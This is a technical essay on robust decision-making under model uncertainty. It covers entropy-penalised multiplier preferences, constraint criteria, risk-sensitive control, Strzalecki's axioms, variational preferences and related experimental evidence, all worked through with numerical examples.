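Plan A can never yield less than 0, so its value stays at or above 0 however low θ goes. Losses without a limit behave differently. Suppose a plan's utility is −(a/2)ε², where ε is a random error with a standard normal distribution and a is a positive number. Its baseline expected utility is −a/2. The opponent's best move is to widen the distribution of ε. Raising its variance from 1 to v makes the total

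−av/2 + (θ/2)(v − 1 − ln v).

For large v, each extra unit of variance does a/2 of damage and costs the opponent almost θ/2. If θ is greater than a, the opponent stops at v = θ/(θ − a), and the value of the plan is

V = (θ/2) ln(1 − a/θ).

If θ ≤ a, the opponent can lower the total without limit, so the plan is worth minus infinity.

| θ, with a = 20 | Worst-case variance of ε | Value |
|---|---|---|
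| infinite | 1 | −10.0 |
| 100 | 1.25 | −11.2 |
| 40 | 2 | −13.9 |
| 25 | 5 | −20.1 |
| 21 | 21 | −32.0 |
| 20 or less | no limit | minus infinity |

Whether the breakdown occurs depends on both the loss and the baseline. With normal errors, a loss that grows in proportion to ε never causes it, as the formula μ − σ²/(2θ) shows, but one that grows with ε² causes it at some values of θ. If the baseline has heavy tails, so that the probability of a loss greater than L shrinks only as a power of L, then E_q[exp(L/θ)] is infinite at every finite θ. An agent with such a baseline cannot use the multiplier criterion, even if she trusts the baseline almost completely, unless her utility has a lower limit.

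### Risk-sensitive control

Engineers used the exponential formula well before anyone interpreted it as expressing doubt about a model. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) studied controllers for a linear system with normal noise. A standard controller minimises the expected value of a quadratic cost, but Jacobson minimised the expected value of an exponential of that cost, which penalises large costs more heavily. If C is the cost, minimising E_q[exp(C/θ)] is the same as maximising −θ ln E_q[exp(−f/θ)] with f = −C. Jacobson also showed that the resulting controllers solve certain games without random noise, including one in which an adversary chooses the disturbances.

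A one-step example shows the effect on behaviour. An object is 1 unit from its target, and the agent can move it towards the target by u. Noise w with variance 1 then displaces it. The cost is

C = ½ [ 20u² + 20(1 − u + w)² ],

so effort and missing the target are equally expensive. An agent who minimises expected cost moves the object by 0.5. The variance of the noise makes no difference to that choice, a property that control theorists call certainty equivalence. An agent who uses the exponential criterion with θ = 40 moves it by 0.67, and one with θ = 25 by 0.83.

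Certainty equivalence fails here, as Jacobson noted, because these answers depend on the variance. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that a modified version still holds. In the example, the agent with θ = 40 can imagine an adversary who pushes the object a further third of a unit away, then treat that push as certain and choose the best response, a move of 0.67. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), lecture notes based on Whittle's later work, calls this adversary the "phantom other".

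When θ falls to 20, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every possible u, so the agent can no longer use the criterion to choose between moves. Whittle calls this "neurotic breakdown", the point where the agent's apprehension overrides everything she knows about the noise. Each problem therefore has a lower limit on θ.

### The same choices from doubt and from risk aversion

The engineers' version contains a single probability distribution, which the agent never questions. The logarithm in V does not affect the order of plans, so ranking them by V gives the same result as ranking them by

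E_q[ −exp(−f/θ) ].

This is ordinary expected utility under the baseline for someone whose utility is −exp(−x/θ) where the doubter's is x. Her utility is concave in x, so she dislikes variation more than the doubter's own scale implies. At θ = 50, her expected utility is −0.222 for plan A and −0.202 for plan B, so she picks B, as the doubter does. The two also agree on every other choice between plans of this kind.

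Strzalecki (2008), in the working version of *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that such choices may not reveal whether an agent is averse to risk or doubts her baseline. He describes two agents who make identical choices. One is risk-averse, with utility −exp(−x) for an amount of money x, and trusts her baseline fully. The other is risk-neutral, with utility x, but doubts her baseline with θ = 1. More generally, if an expected-utility maximiser's utility has an upper limit, an observer can describe her as a doubter with any value of θ by adjusting her utility function.

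The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose she picks plan B at θ = 50 because she doubts the failure probability of 0.1. If ten thousand trial runs confirm it, she has reason to raise θ, and above 66 she would switch to A. The same runs would give her no reason to switch if she had picked B out of risk aversion. Strzalecki makes a similar point about economic policy. Economists have tried to calculate how much people would gain from having their uncertainty about the model removed, and the answer depends on how much of people's caution is attributed to doubt. If their choices cannot reveal how much is due to doubt, the estimate rests on an arbitrary assumption.

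Mistaken pessimism is another possible explanation. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* applies the same kind of tilt to asset prices, where it shifts the mean of the economic shocks. The shift can represent the price investors put on risk, an error in their beliefs or a worst case they guard against. Prices alone can't distinguish these interpretations. According to QuantEcon, in 2015 Piazzesi and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters to divide the shift between a distortion in beliefs and a smaller price of risk.

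### Strzalecki's axioms

The doubter and the believer do differ in some choices, and Strzalecki's paper, published in 2011, identifies those choices by finding axioms for the multiplier criterion. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini had already given axioms in 2006 for the variational criterion, which replaces θR(p||q) with a general penalty c(p). They doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy, which they regarded as a convenient formula.

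Strzalecki keeps Anscombe and Aumann's framework of states and lotteries. Weak order, continuity, monotonicity, uncertainty aversion and non-degeneracy carry over from maxmin expected utility, but certainty independence must be dropped. For example, an agent with θ = 50 prefers B to A at full stakes, but if she mixes each with a sure zero, leaving a tenth of the stakes, she values A at 8.9 and B at 8.0. The penalty per nat is fixed in units of utility, so doubt affects her choices less when the stakes are smaller.

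Weak certainty independence replaces it:

If αf + (1−α)k ≿ αg + (1−α)k, then αf + (1−α)k′ ≿ αg + (1−α)k′, for any sure outcomes k and k′.

The mixing weight α now stays the same and only the sure outcome changes. Replacing the sure zero with a sure 20 adds 18 to the value of both mixtures, so the mixture with A still has the higher value. There is also a technical condition, weak monotone continuity, which always holds when the number of states is finite.

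These axioms together allow any variational criterion. To arrive at relative entropy, Strzalecki adds Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose two plans yield the same result whenever some event E does not occur. The principle says that their ranking must not depend on what that common result is. Written f_E h for the plan that yields f if E occurs and h otherwise, it requires that

if f_E h ≿ g_E h, then f_E h′ ≿ g_E h′, for all h and h′.

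Strzalecki proves that if at least three separate events matter to the agent, a preference satisfies all these axioms exactly when it has a multiplier representation. The baseline q is then unique. Utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and θ depends on the unit, so making the unit ten times smaller makes θ ten times larger. The three-event requirement excludes cases like the running example, which has only two states, so the sure-thing principle restricts almost nothing.

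No axiom mentions entropy, and the proof shows where it comes from. The sure-thing principle makes the states separable. Along with the other axioms, it implies that the agent ranks plans by E_q[φ(f)] for some increasing function φ, and uncertainty aversion makes φ concave. Weak certainty independence implies that adding the same constant k to two plans never changes their ranking. The functions φ(x + k) and φ(x) must therefore represent the same preferences, which is possible only if

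φ(x + k) = α(k) φ(x) + β(k), with α(k) positive.

The only increasing concave solutions are straight lines, which give expected utility, and negative exponentials of the form −exp(−x/θ). The closed form turns the exponential case back into a minimum with a relative entropy penalty. Any other measure of distance between distributions would violate the sure-thing principle.

### What the sure-thing principle costs

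Ellsberg's three-colour urn directly challenges this principle. A maxmin agent prefers a bet on black to a bet on red when yellow pays nothing, and reverses her preference when yellow pays 10 in both bets. If the states are the three colours, a multiplier agent cannot reverse her preference in this way at any θ, because yellow contributes the same term to both scores. The criterion therefore seems to exclude one of the choices that led people to study ambiguity.

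The entropy penalty can reproduce Ellsberg's choices if the states are the possible contents of the urn. Suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all red or all yellow, and the baseline makes the two cases equally likely. Given the contents, each bet is a lottery with known odds. A bet on black has an expected utility of 3.33 in both cases. A bet on red has an expected utility of 6.67 if the balls are red and 0 if they are yellow, so at θ = 10 it is worth 2.8, less than the bet on black. If yellow also pays, the bet on red-or-yellow is worth 6.67 in both cases, while the bet on black-or-yellow is worth 6.1. These choices satisfy the sure-thing principle because, when the states are the urn's contents, the extra payment on yellow is not a common result of the two bets.

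Whether a multiplier agent behaves like Ellsberg's subjects thus depends on which uncertainties the modeller treats as states and which as lotteries, because the criterion applies doubt only to states. If the modeller reclassifies the draw of the ball from one to the other, the agent's choices change even though the urn is the same.

### Separating doubt from risk aversion

The same distinction lets us tell the doubter from the believer. A multiplier agent values a lottery with known odds by its ordinary expected utility and applies the exponential only across states. In an example with Ellsberg's two urns, the prize is $100 and the baseline gives each colour in the undisclosed urn a probability of one half. The doubter has utility x for x dollars and θ = 100, while the believer has utility −exp(−x/100) and does not doubt the baseline.

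| | Bet on the known urn | Bet on the undisclosed urn |
|---|---|---|
| Doubter | $50 | $38 |
| Believer | $38 | $38 |

An observer who sees only bets on the undisclosed urn cannot tell these two people apart. Once bets on the known urn are also available, only the doubter pays extra for them.

Strzalecki proposes using the two prices to measure an agent's θ. The price of the known urn reveals the curvature of her utility for money, because doubt plays no part in it. The difference between the prices then reveals θ. Suppose someone values a bet on the known urn at $25 and one on the undisclosed urn at $20. The first price fits a utility equal to the square root of the money, since √25 is half of √100. On that scale the undisclosed bet is worth √20, or 4.47, and solving

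−θ ln( ½ exp(−10/θ) + ½ ) = 4.47

gives a θ of about 23.5. The calculation assumes that she treats the two colours symmetrically and that her utility belongs to a simple family of functions. With a more flexible family, the experimenter would need more prices to pin down its shape.

Few decisions outside a laboratory come with known odds. Strzalecki therefore gives a second set of axioms for an agent who faces two sources of uncertainty and has only personal probabilities for both. The agent maximises expected utility for one source and applies the entropy penalty to the other. The engineer might trust her probabilities for a component her firm has used for decades but doubt those for the new process. If she prefers bets on the old component to bets on the new process, even though she considers both equally likely to pay, her choices reveal the doubt without any urn of known composition.

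## Fixed sets, penalties and the general form that covers both

An engineer may find it hard to say how many units of utility a nat should cost, and easier to say how wrong her baseline could be. Hansen and Sargent's 2001 paper also contains a criterion for her. The constraint criterion values a plan by its lowest expected utility over every distribution within a fixed relative entropy η of the baseline:

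K_η(f) = min E_p[f], over all p with R(p||q) ≤ η.

This is maxmin expected utility with a particular set, often called an entropy ball. In the running example, the ball is a range of failure probabilities around 0.1. With η = 0.02 the range extends up to 0.165, so plan A is worth 83.5 and still beats plan B's 80. The upper end reaches 0.2 when η is 0.0444, and with any larger η the agent picks B.

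Each row of the table pairs an η with the θ at which a multiplier agent has the same worst case for plan A.

| η | Worst failure probability | Value of A under the constraint | Matching θ | Value of A under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.165 | 83.5 | 174 | 87.0 |
| 0.044 | 0.20 | 80.0 | 123 | 85.5 |
| 0.073 | 0.23 | 76.8 | 100 | 84.1 |
| 0.154 | 0.30 | 70.0 | 74 | 81.4 |
| 0.511 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 46 | 73.2 |

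In the third and fourth rows, the constraint agent picks B and the penalty agent picks A, although both use the same distribution. The constraint agent makes no adjustment for using 0.23, while the penalty agent adds 7.3 to A's score because 0.23 is 0.073 nats from her baseline. Economists often treat the two criteria as interchangeable, so these disagreements are surprising at first.

### From a limit to a price

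The case for treating them as interchangeable rests on Lagrange multipliers. For a single plan f, we can write the constraint criterion as

K_η(f) = min over p of max over θ ≥ 0 of { E_p[f] + θ(R(p||q) − η) }.

If p lies outside the ball, the term in brackets is positive and the maximum is infinite, so the minimum never falls there. If p lies inside, the best θ is zero and only the expected utility is left. Expected utility is linear in p and relative entropy is convex in p, which allows us to swap the minimum and the maximum. The inner minimum is then the multiplier value V_θ(f) less θη, so

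K_η(f) = max over θ ≥ 0 of { V_θ(f) − θη }.

For plan A and η = 0.073, the maximum is 84.1 − 7.3 = 76.8, reached at θ = 100. The multiplier θ is also the rate at which the plan loses value as the limit η loosens, so near η = 0.073 each extra hundredth of a nat lowers plan A's value by about 1 unit of utility.

Hansen and colleagues point out that the right θ depends on the plan. Changing the probabilities doesn't change the value of plan B, so its multiplier is zero. An agent with η = 0.073 in effect applies a penalty of 100 per nat when she evaluates plan A and zero when she evaluates plan B, whereas a multiplier agent applies the same penalty per nat to every plan.

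To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compare whole decision problems and not single plans. Let K(η) be the value of the best available plan under the constraint, and M(θ) the value of the best available plan under the penalty. Choosing the best plan and choosing θ are both maximisations, and their order makes no difference, so

K(η) = max over θ ≥ 0 of { M(θ) − θη }.

Every plan that solves the constraint problem therefore also solves the penalty problem for some θ. With η = 0.073, that θ is 0, not 100. When θ = 0, the opponent can change the probabilities without penalty, so A is worth 0 and the penalty agent picks B, as the constraint agent does.

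The return journey, from a given θ to a matching η, is harder. The formula one would like is

M(θ) = min over η ≥ 0 of { K(η) + θη },

which would make K and M a pair of Legendre transforms, each recoverable from the other. In general the left side can be smaller than the right. Hansen and colleagues obtain equality by assuming that the order of moves in the game does not matter:

max over f of min over p { E_p[f] + θR(p||q) } = min over p of max over f { E_p[f] + θR(p||q) }.

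On the left, the agent commits to a plan and the opponent responds. On the right, the opponent commits to a distribution and the agent responds, so the agent does at least as well as on the left.

The condition fails in the running example when the agent has only two plans. At θ = 100, an agent who moves first picks A and scores 84.1. If the opponent moves first and chooses 0.23, she answers with B and scores 87.3, which is 80 plus the penalty of 7.3. The opponent does better to choose 0.2, where both plans have an expected utility of 80 and the penalty is 4.4. The agent then scores 84.4, which is 0.3 more than when she moves first.

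### Mixtures close the gap

Suppose the agent can split her work between the two plans and that her utility is proportional to the shares. She now has a continuous range of plans, and at θ = 100 she does best to put a share of 0.81 into A. The mixture yields 96.2 if the process works and 15.1 if it fails. Its worst-case failure probability is 0.2, its expected utility there is 80, and its value is

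80 + 100 × 0.0444 = 84.4.

This equals the score of an agent who moves second, so the order of moves no longer matters. K(0.0444) is 80, so the formula for M(θ) also holds. The penalty of 100 per nat corresponds to a limit of 0.0444 nats, not to the 0.073 nats between the baseline and the worst case for A alone.

Hansen and colleagues warn that neither parameter necessarily determines the other uniquely. In this example, every θ between 0 and 123 corresponds to the same η of 0.0444. Across this range, the best share of A rises in proportion to θ, from 0 to 100%, while the worst-case probability stays at 0.2. A constraint agent with η = 0.0444 values all of these mixtures at 80, so she is willing to choose the penalty agent's mixture but has no reason to prefer it. She puts everything into B if η is slightly larger and everything into A if it is slightly smaller.

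The equivalence therefore covers the plan the agent ends up with, and says little about how she ranks the others. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, shows how different the two rankings are. A multiplier agent behaves like a constraint agent whose η changes from plan to plan. For each plan f it equals

η(f) = min R(p||q), over all p with E_p[f] = V_θ(f).

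A multiplier agent with θ = 100 values plan A at 84.1, which is the plan's expected utility at a failure probability of 0.159. That probability is 0.016 nats from the baseline, so a constraint agent with η = 0.016 would give A the same value. But Xue shows that the two criteria rank all plans the same way only if both reduce to expected utility under the baseline.

The equivalence is still useful in applied work because the penalty problem is usually easier to solve, while a limit in nats is easier to interpret. But if the choice is among a few indivisible plans, an analyst who converts one parameter into the other may recommend a different plan.

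### The pessimistic Bayesian

Hansen and colleagues are interested in the exchange of minimum and maximum partly because it links robust choices to ordinary ones. Let f* be the agent's plan and p* the opponent's distribution when the order of moves does not matter. Then f* is a best response to p*. The penalty θR(p*||q) does not depend on her plan, so f* maximizes expected utility under p*. An agent who fully believed p* and had no concern for robustness could therefore choose the same plan.

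In the example with mixtures, this Bayesian believes that the process fails with probability 0.2. Both plans are then worth 80 to her, so the mixture is as good as any other choice. Without mixtures, the reading no longer holds for plan A. A's worst-case failure probability is 0.23, and a Bayesian who believed that figure would choose B. Bayesians who put the probability below 0.2 would choose A, but their beliefs are less pessimistic than A's worst case.

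This result answers the common complaint that worst-case reasoning leads to plans no sensible belief could justify. When mixtures are available, the robust plan is optimal under at least one belief about the process. But p* does not represent what the agent actually believes, because it depends on the alternatives. If plan B paid 85 instead of 80, the pessimistic Bayesian at θ = 100 would need a failure probability of 0.15, and if B paid 78 she would need 0.22. Yet B's payoff is not evidence about how often the process fails. An observer who saw all three choices could therefore rule out that the agent is a Bayesian, though any one of them alone would be consistent with it.

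### Variational preferences

The constraint and the penalty are two ways to restrict an imagined opponent. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow a much wider range of restrictions. Their variational criterion is

V(f) = min { E_p[f] + c(p) }, over all distributions p,

where the cost c(p) is zero, positive or infinite. At least one distribution must have a cost of zero, or else a sure 80 would be worth more than 80. The cost must also be convex, so that an average of two distributions never costs more than the average of their costs. A technical condition, lower semicontinuity, ensures that the minimum exists.

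| Criterion | Cost c(p) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 if p = q, infinite otherwise |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0 if p is in C, infinite otherwise |
| Constraint | 0 if R(p\|\|q) ≤ η, infinite otherwise |
| Multiplier | θR(p\|\|q) |
| Mean-variance | (θ/2) Σ (p(s) − q(s))² / q(s) |

The mean-variance rule, which comes from Harry Markowitz and James Tobin's work on investment, scores a plan by its mean minus a multiple of its variance. An earlier version of the paper, *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004), lists this rule as a special case. With the cost in the table, the variational value equals the baseline mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. This formula only approximates the value under an entropy penalty.

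The match holds only while no payoff exceeds the mean by more than θ. A plan that pays 300 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 30 and a variance of 8,100. The mean-variance rule scores it at −10.5 and so ranks it below a sure zero, even though it can never pay less than zero. A variational agent can't rank it that low, because variational preferences are monotone. To reproduce the score of −10.5, the opponent would have to give the prize a negative probability. The lowest he can go is zero, where the expected payoff is zero and the penalty is 5.6, so the plan is worth 5.6.

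### How the axiom produces a cost

The axioms are the same as for maxmin expected utility, except that weak certainty independence, which also appears in Strzalecki's theorem, replaces full certainty independence. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) gives a short derivation of the cost function from this weaker axiom.

The weak axiom implies that adding a constant to a plan in every state adds the same constant to its value, V(f + k) = V(f) + k. This turns uncertainty aversion into a stronger property. Let r = V(g) − V(f). Then f + r is exactly as good as g, and uncertainty aversion says that mixing the two does no harm:

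V( α(f + r) + (1−α)g ) ≥ V(g).

The left side equals V(αf + (1−α)g) + αr, so subtracting αr gives

V( αf + (1−α)g ) ≥ αV(f) + (1−α)V(g).

V is therefore concave, and a concave function is the minimum of the flat surfaces that touch it from above. Monotonicity and the rule about constants make the slopes of each surface a probability distribution, as in the maxmin theorem. The surface's height at the origin is the penalty on that distribution. Full certainty independence also requires V(λf) = λV(f), which forces every surface in the minimum to pass through the origin. This removes the penalties and leaves only a set of distributions.

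The cost has a meaning in terms of choices. It is the largest amount by which the value of any plan exceeds its expected utility under p:

c(p) = sup { V(f) − E_p[f] }, taken over all plans f.

An observer could start with plan A to find the penalty for a failure probability of 0.3. A multiplier agent with θ = 100 values plan A at 84.1, and its expected utility at 0.3 is 70, so the penalty is at least 14.1. A similar plan that pays 135 if the process works is worth 109.9 to her, and its expected utility at 0.3 is 94.5. No plan gives a larger difference than this 15.4, so it is the penalty, and it matches 100 times the 0.154 nats in the definition.

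A lower penalty function means more aversion to ambiguity. If one agent's penalty is no higher than another's at every distribution, she never values a plan more than the other does, and both value a sure outcome equally. So whenever she chooses an uncertain plan over a sure outcome, the other agent does too. A maxmin agent and a multiplier agent often cannot be ranked this way, since the maxmin agent's penalty is zero at every distribution in her set, while the multiplier agent's is zero only at the baseline.

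*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) examines how much an observer can learn about the cost function from choices. If utility has no upper or lower limit, only one cost function fits the choices for a given utility scale. If it has both, several can fit. For example, the maxmin agent with failure probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25 assigns an infinite cost to 0.3, but if all payoffs lie between 0 and 100, a cost of 5 has the same effect. Raising the failure probability from 0.25 to 0.3 lowers a plan's expected payoff by at most 5, so the opponent never gains by choosing 0.3.

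The same holds further out if the penalty rises by 1 for each extra percentage point. The sharp edge of a maxmin set may therefore be undetectable from the agent's choices, because for stakes of limited size, a penalty that rises steeply enough outside the set produces exactly the same behaviour.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also identify which distributions the agent treats as possible. They count her as sure of a ranking between two plans if it survives mixing both with any third plan. These sure rankings follow Bewley's unanimity rule for some closed convex set of distributions, which is the smallest such set to which the opponent's choice can be confined without changing any plan's value. For a maxmin agent, the set is C. For a multiplier agent in the running example, it contains every failure probability from 0 to 1, because all of them are within 2.303 nats of the baseline and so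 have a finite penalty. She is therefore sure that one plan is better than another only if it does at least as well in both states.

### Changing the stakes

The two versions of certainty independence make different predictions when all payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose every payoff in the running example doubles, so that A yields 200 or 0 and B yields 160. At θ = 100, A is worth 150.6 to the multiplier agent, so she switches to B. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect on her choice as halving θ. A maxmin agent whose range ends at 0.25 used to compare 75 with 80 and now compares 150 with 160. She still chooses B, because a change of scale never reverses a maxmin ranking.

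Adding a constant to every payoff leaves both rankings unchanged. If every payoff rises by 1,000, the multiplier agent compares 1,084.1 with 1,080 and still chooses A. This invariance holds for every variational criterion.

In Xue's terms, doubling the payoffs of plan A raises the multiplier agent's η for it from 0.016 to 0.089. If she can mix the plans, she cuts A's share from 0.81 to 0.41. The difference between her payoffs when the process works and when it fails stays at 81 units, whatever the size of the project.

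The multiplier agent's choices also depend on which decisions she considers together. Suppose she has two identical orders to fill, and both depend on whether the same process works. She chooses A for each order if she considers them separately. But if she considers them together, she chooses A for one and B for the other, which is worth 164.1, compared with 160 for B on both and 150.6 for A on both. So she needs to know how large the whole problem is before she can decide any part of it. The maxmin agent picks B for both orders either way.

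### What experiments find

Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, ran a version of this test with Ellsberg urns. They recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and dropped eight who repeatedly chose plainly worse options. The remaining 70 considered bets that paid 30 euros or nothing. For each bet, Baillon and Placido found the known probability of winning 30 euros that the participant thought was equally good. That probability serves as the bet's utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

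One urn held 5 red balls, 5 black balls and 10 that were yellow or green in an unknown proportion. If a bet on yellow also wins on red, the chance of winning rises by 0.25, whatever the proportion. Any variational agent's matching chance, the known chance of winning that she considers as good as the bet, must then rise by 0.25 too. Removing the red and black balls instead doubles the chance of drawing yellow, again whatever the proportion. A maxmin agent's matching chance then doubles, while a multiplier agent's at most doubles, because her caution grows as the bet is scaled up.

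Participants departed from both predictions. In the four tests that added a fixed chance, the matching chance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points more than predicted. In the six tests that changed the scale, the matching chance for the smaller bet was 1 to 3 points below its proportional share. On average, people became less averse to ambiguity as a bet improved, whether by addition or by multiplication.

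People tend to distort known probabilities, and Baillon and Placido calculate that this could produce errors about as large as these averages. They therefore classified each participant separately, allowed a margin of 5%, and left out the scale tests most vulnerable to this distortion.

| Ambiguity aversion as the bet improves | By a fixed amount | In proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 31 | 34 |
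| Stays constant | 29 | 26 |
| Rises | 10 | 10 |

For about 40% of the participants, ambiguity aversion stayed constant when a fixed amount was added, as every variational criterion requires. The multiplier criterion also requires aversion to rise with scale. Of the 29 participants who were clearly averse to ambiguity, three showed this combination. Four were constant on both tests, as maxmin predicts, and 11 became less averse on both.

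*Ellsberg Re-revisited* describes a second experiment, which included policy makers as well as students. Ambiguity aversion again fell when a bet improved by a fixed amount, but it stayed constant when the scale changed. Both experiments are therefore evidence against the axiom that all variational criteria share. Their results on scale differ, though neither showed the growing caution that makes the multiplier agent switch to B.

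I would not give this evidence much weight in choosing a rule for a large engineering or policy decision. Participants in Rotterdam could win at most 30 euros on a bet, and a person who is indifferent to the scale of such bets may well become cautious when failure would be ruinous. Baillon and Placido also paid each participant for one choice drawn at random, so someone who treated the whole session as a single gamble could hedge between yellow and green and appear less averse than she is. The results are a stronger objection to using variational criteria to predict how people behave.

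Xue's generalisation is designed for such people. It keeps the other variational axioms, with an unlimited range of utility, and weakens the one about constants. If an uncertain plan is at least as good as a sure outcome, it must remain so when both improve by the same amount, but a strict preference for the sure outcome may not survive the same improvement. An agent might consider failure probabilities up to 0.25 when a failure would leave her with nothing, and only up to 0.15 when it would leave her with 1,000. She would pick B in the first case and A in the second, where A is worth 1,085 and B 1,080.

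Xue gives three equivalent formulas for these preferences. The first is a constraint criterion in which the size of the set depends on the plan and never grows when all the plan's payoffs rise together. The second is α-maxmin, with a weight on the worst case that also depends on the plan and never grows when all its payoffs rise together. In the third, the variational cost becomes c(E_p[f], p), so a distribution may cost more when the expected utility under it is higher. Aversion may now fall with scale as well, at least when payoffs are not too low. But the agent has to decide both how much doubt to have and how it should vary with her payoffs.

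## Should worst cases count less the further they lie from the baseline?

The argument for an entropy penalty rests on the claims that alternatives to the baseline differ in plausibility by degree, that they become less plausible the further they lie from it, and that less plausible alternatives should have less influence on the choice.

The claim about degrees is the easiest to accept. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) describes someone who estimates the probability that a reactor part will fail under extreme conditions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval from 0.00005 to 0.00065. These data give more reason to take 0.0004 seriously than 0.0006. A single fixed set cannot represent that difference, because each distribution is either in or out.

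Another argument for the penalty is that the edge of such a set is arbitrary, but in practice this does less harm than one might expect. Stretching the engineer's range from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers plan A's value only from 75 to 74. The penalty also depends on an arbitrary number, θ. The choice between A and B switches at a θ of about 66, and few people could justify choosing 66 over 65. The edge matters more when the set is a short list of estimates, as with John's medical websites, because one more estimate can change his worst case a good deal.

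### Does distance track plausibility?

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues treat a model's closeness to those an agent has reasons to consider as a measure of its plausibility, given the agent's information. Relative entropy measures something slightly different, although its statistical meaning seems to support this treatment. R(p||q) is the rate at which future data would count against the baseline q if p were true. It doesn't measure how well p fits the data the engineer already has, which she also wants to know.

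Suppose her baseline of 0.1 comes from two failures in twenty trials. A failure probability of 0.2 makes that record 48% as likely as the baseline does. In general, if the baseline matches the observed frequencies in n trials, this ratio is

exp(−n R(q||p)),

with the two distributions in the opposite order from the penalty. For small shifts the order hardly matters. For an outcome that has never occurred it matters a great deal. If a third outcome didn't appear in the twenty trials, an alternative that gives it a probability of 0.01 still makes the record 82% as likely as a baseline of zero does. The data barely count against this alternative, yet R(p||q) is infinite.

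Neither version accounts for why the baseline might be wrong. Suppose the engineer's main worry is a hot day on which several parts fail together, which would raise the failure probability to 0.35. She has no particular reason to consider 0.2. But 0.35 lies 0.227 nats from her baseline and 0.2 only 0.044, so the penalty treats the error she has reason to expect as about five times as far away.

Relative entropy also does not depend on consequences. Raising the probability of a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a relative entropy of about 0.014 nats, less than the 0.020 for moving a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. This is correct as a measure of evidence. If the higher probability is true, it takes about 213 observations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the lower one, compared with 149 tosses for the coin. The severity of a catastrophe is not evidence of its probability,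 so a measure of plausibility should leave it out. But a tenfold increase in the risk of catastrophe usually matters more than a slight bias in a coin, so a small relative entropy does not imply a small error in the decision.

All of these distances are measured from the baseline, so an error in the baseline moves the centre of the weighting. If the true failure probability is 0.35, plan A is worth 65, less than the sure 80 from plan B. An agent with a baseline of 0.1 and θ = 100 still values plan A at 84.1 and chooses it, so the penalty does not protect her from her wrong baseline. With the same θ and a baseline of 0.3, she would value plan A at 58.4 and choose plan B. The penalty is therefore most useful to the people who need it least, because they have good reason to think their baseline is roughly right.

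### A fixed charge against a growing loss

Someone could accept that less plausible alternatives should have less influence and still reject the penalty. A Bayesian averages over all the alternatives, weighting each by its probability. The multiplier criterion instead values a plan using only the distribution that gives the lowest total of expected utility plus a penalty for distance from the baseline. For plan A at θ = 100, that distribution has a failure probability of 0.23, and the others matter only in that none gives a lower total.

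The penalty for a given distribution also does not depend on the stakes, so a large enough loss can outweigh it. The table shows the sure loss an agent would accept to avoid a loss with a baseline probability of 0.001. The constraint agent considers every probability up to 0.01, which corresponds to a limit of 0.014 nats.

| Loss | Given up under the baseline | Under the constraint | Under the penalty, θ = 100 | Worst-case probability under the penalty |
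|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 5 | 13.8 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 314 | 0.96 |

When the possible loss is 100, the penalty agent is less cautious than the maxmin agent. When it is 1,000, she would give up nearly a third of that amount to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk, because her worst case makes the disaster almost certain. That worst case lies 6.4 nats from the baseline and carries a penalty of 643 units, but its expected loss is 957, which leaves 314 after the penalty is subtracted. She could raise θ for this decision, but she would then be choosing θ to fit the stakes even though her trust in the baseline has not changed.

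One might expect the opposite from a method that discounts remote possibilities. A hard limit keeps the probability at 0.01 no matter how large the loss.

### States the baseline excludes

Suppose that the process behind plan A could also explode, with a utility of −10,000, and that the engineer's baseline gives this state a probability of zero. The infinite penalty then keeps the explosion out of her worst case. At θ = 100, she still values plan A at 84.1, and she would even if the explosion were a thousand times worse.

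If the baseline probability of an explosion is instead one in a million, Plan A's baseline expected utility falls by about 0.01, but its value under the penalty falls to about −8,600. The agent ignored the explosion when the baseline ruled it out, but now the explosion dominates the agent's evaluation of the plan. So the penalty also has a sharp cutoff, between impossible and nearly impossible events, and the models people write down are least reliable about that difference.

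Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build this feature into one of their axioms. If two acts are almost surely equal under every model the agent has reason to consider, she must be indifferent between them. An agent with one model must therefore ignore what happens in any state to which that model assigns zero probability. The axiom is reasonable when zero probability means that the state is impossible, but hard to defend when it only means that the modeller didn't think of the state. A maxmin agent can include a distribution under which the process explodes, but only if she thinks of it.

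### Other distances

Relative entropy belongs to a family called f-divergences, which all have the form

D(p||q) = Σ q(s) φ( p(s)/q(s) ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1 gives relative entropy, and φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared distance, which appeared earlier as the cost behind the mean-variance rule. Two other members are relative entropy in the reverse order and total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. The Wasserstein distance is not an f-divergence. It measures how much probability one has to move to turn q into p, multiplied by how far it has to travel, so it requires a separate measure of the distance d between states.

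| Distance | Coin, 0.5 to 0.6 | Catastrophe, 0.001 to 0.01 | New state, 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, R(p\|\|q) | 0.020 | 0.014 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.020 | 0.041 | infinite |
| Reverse relative entropy, R(q\|\|p) | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
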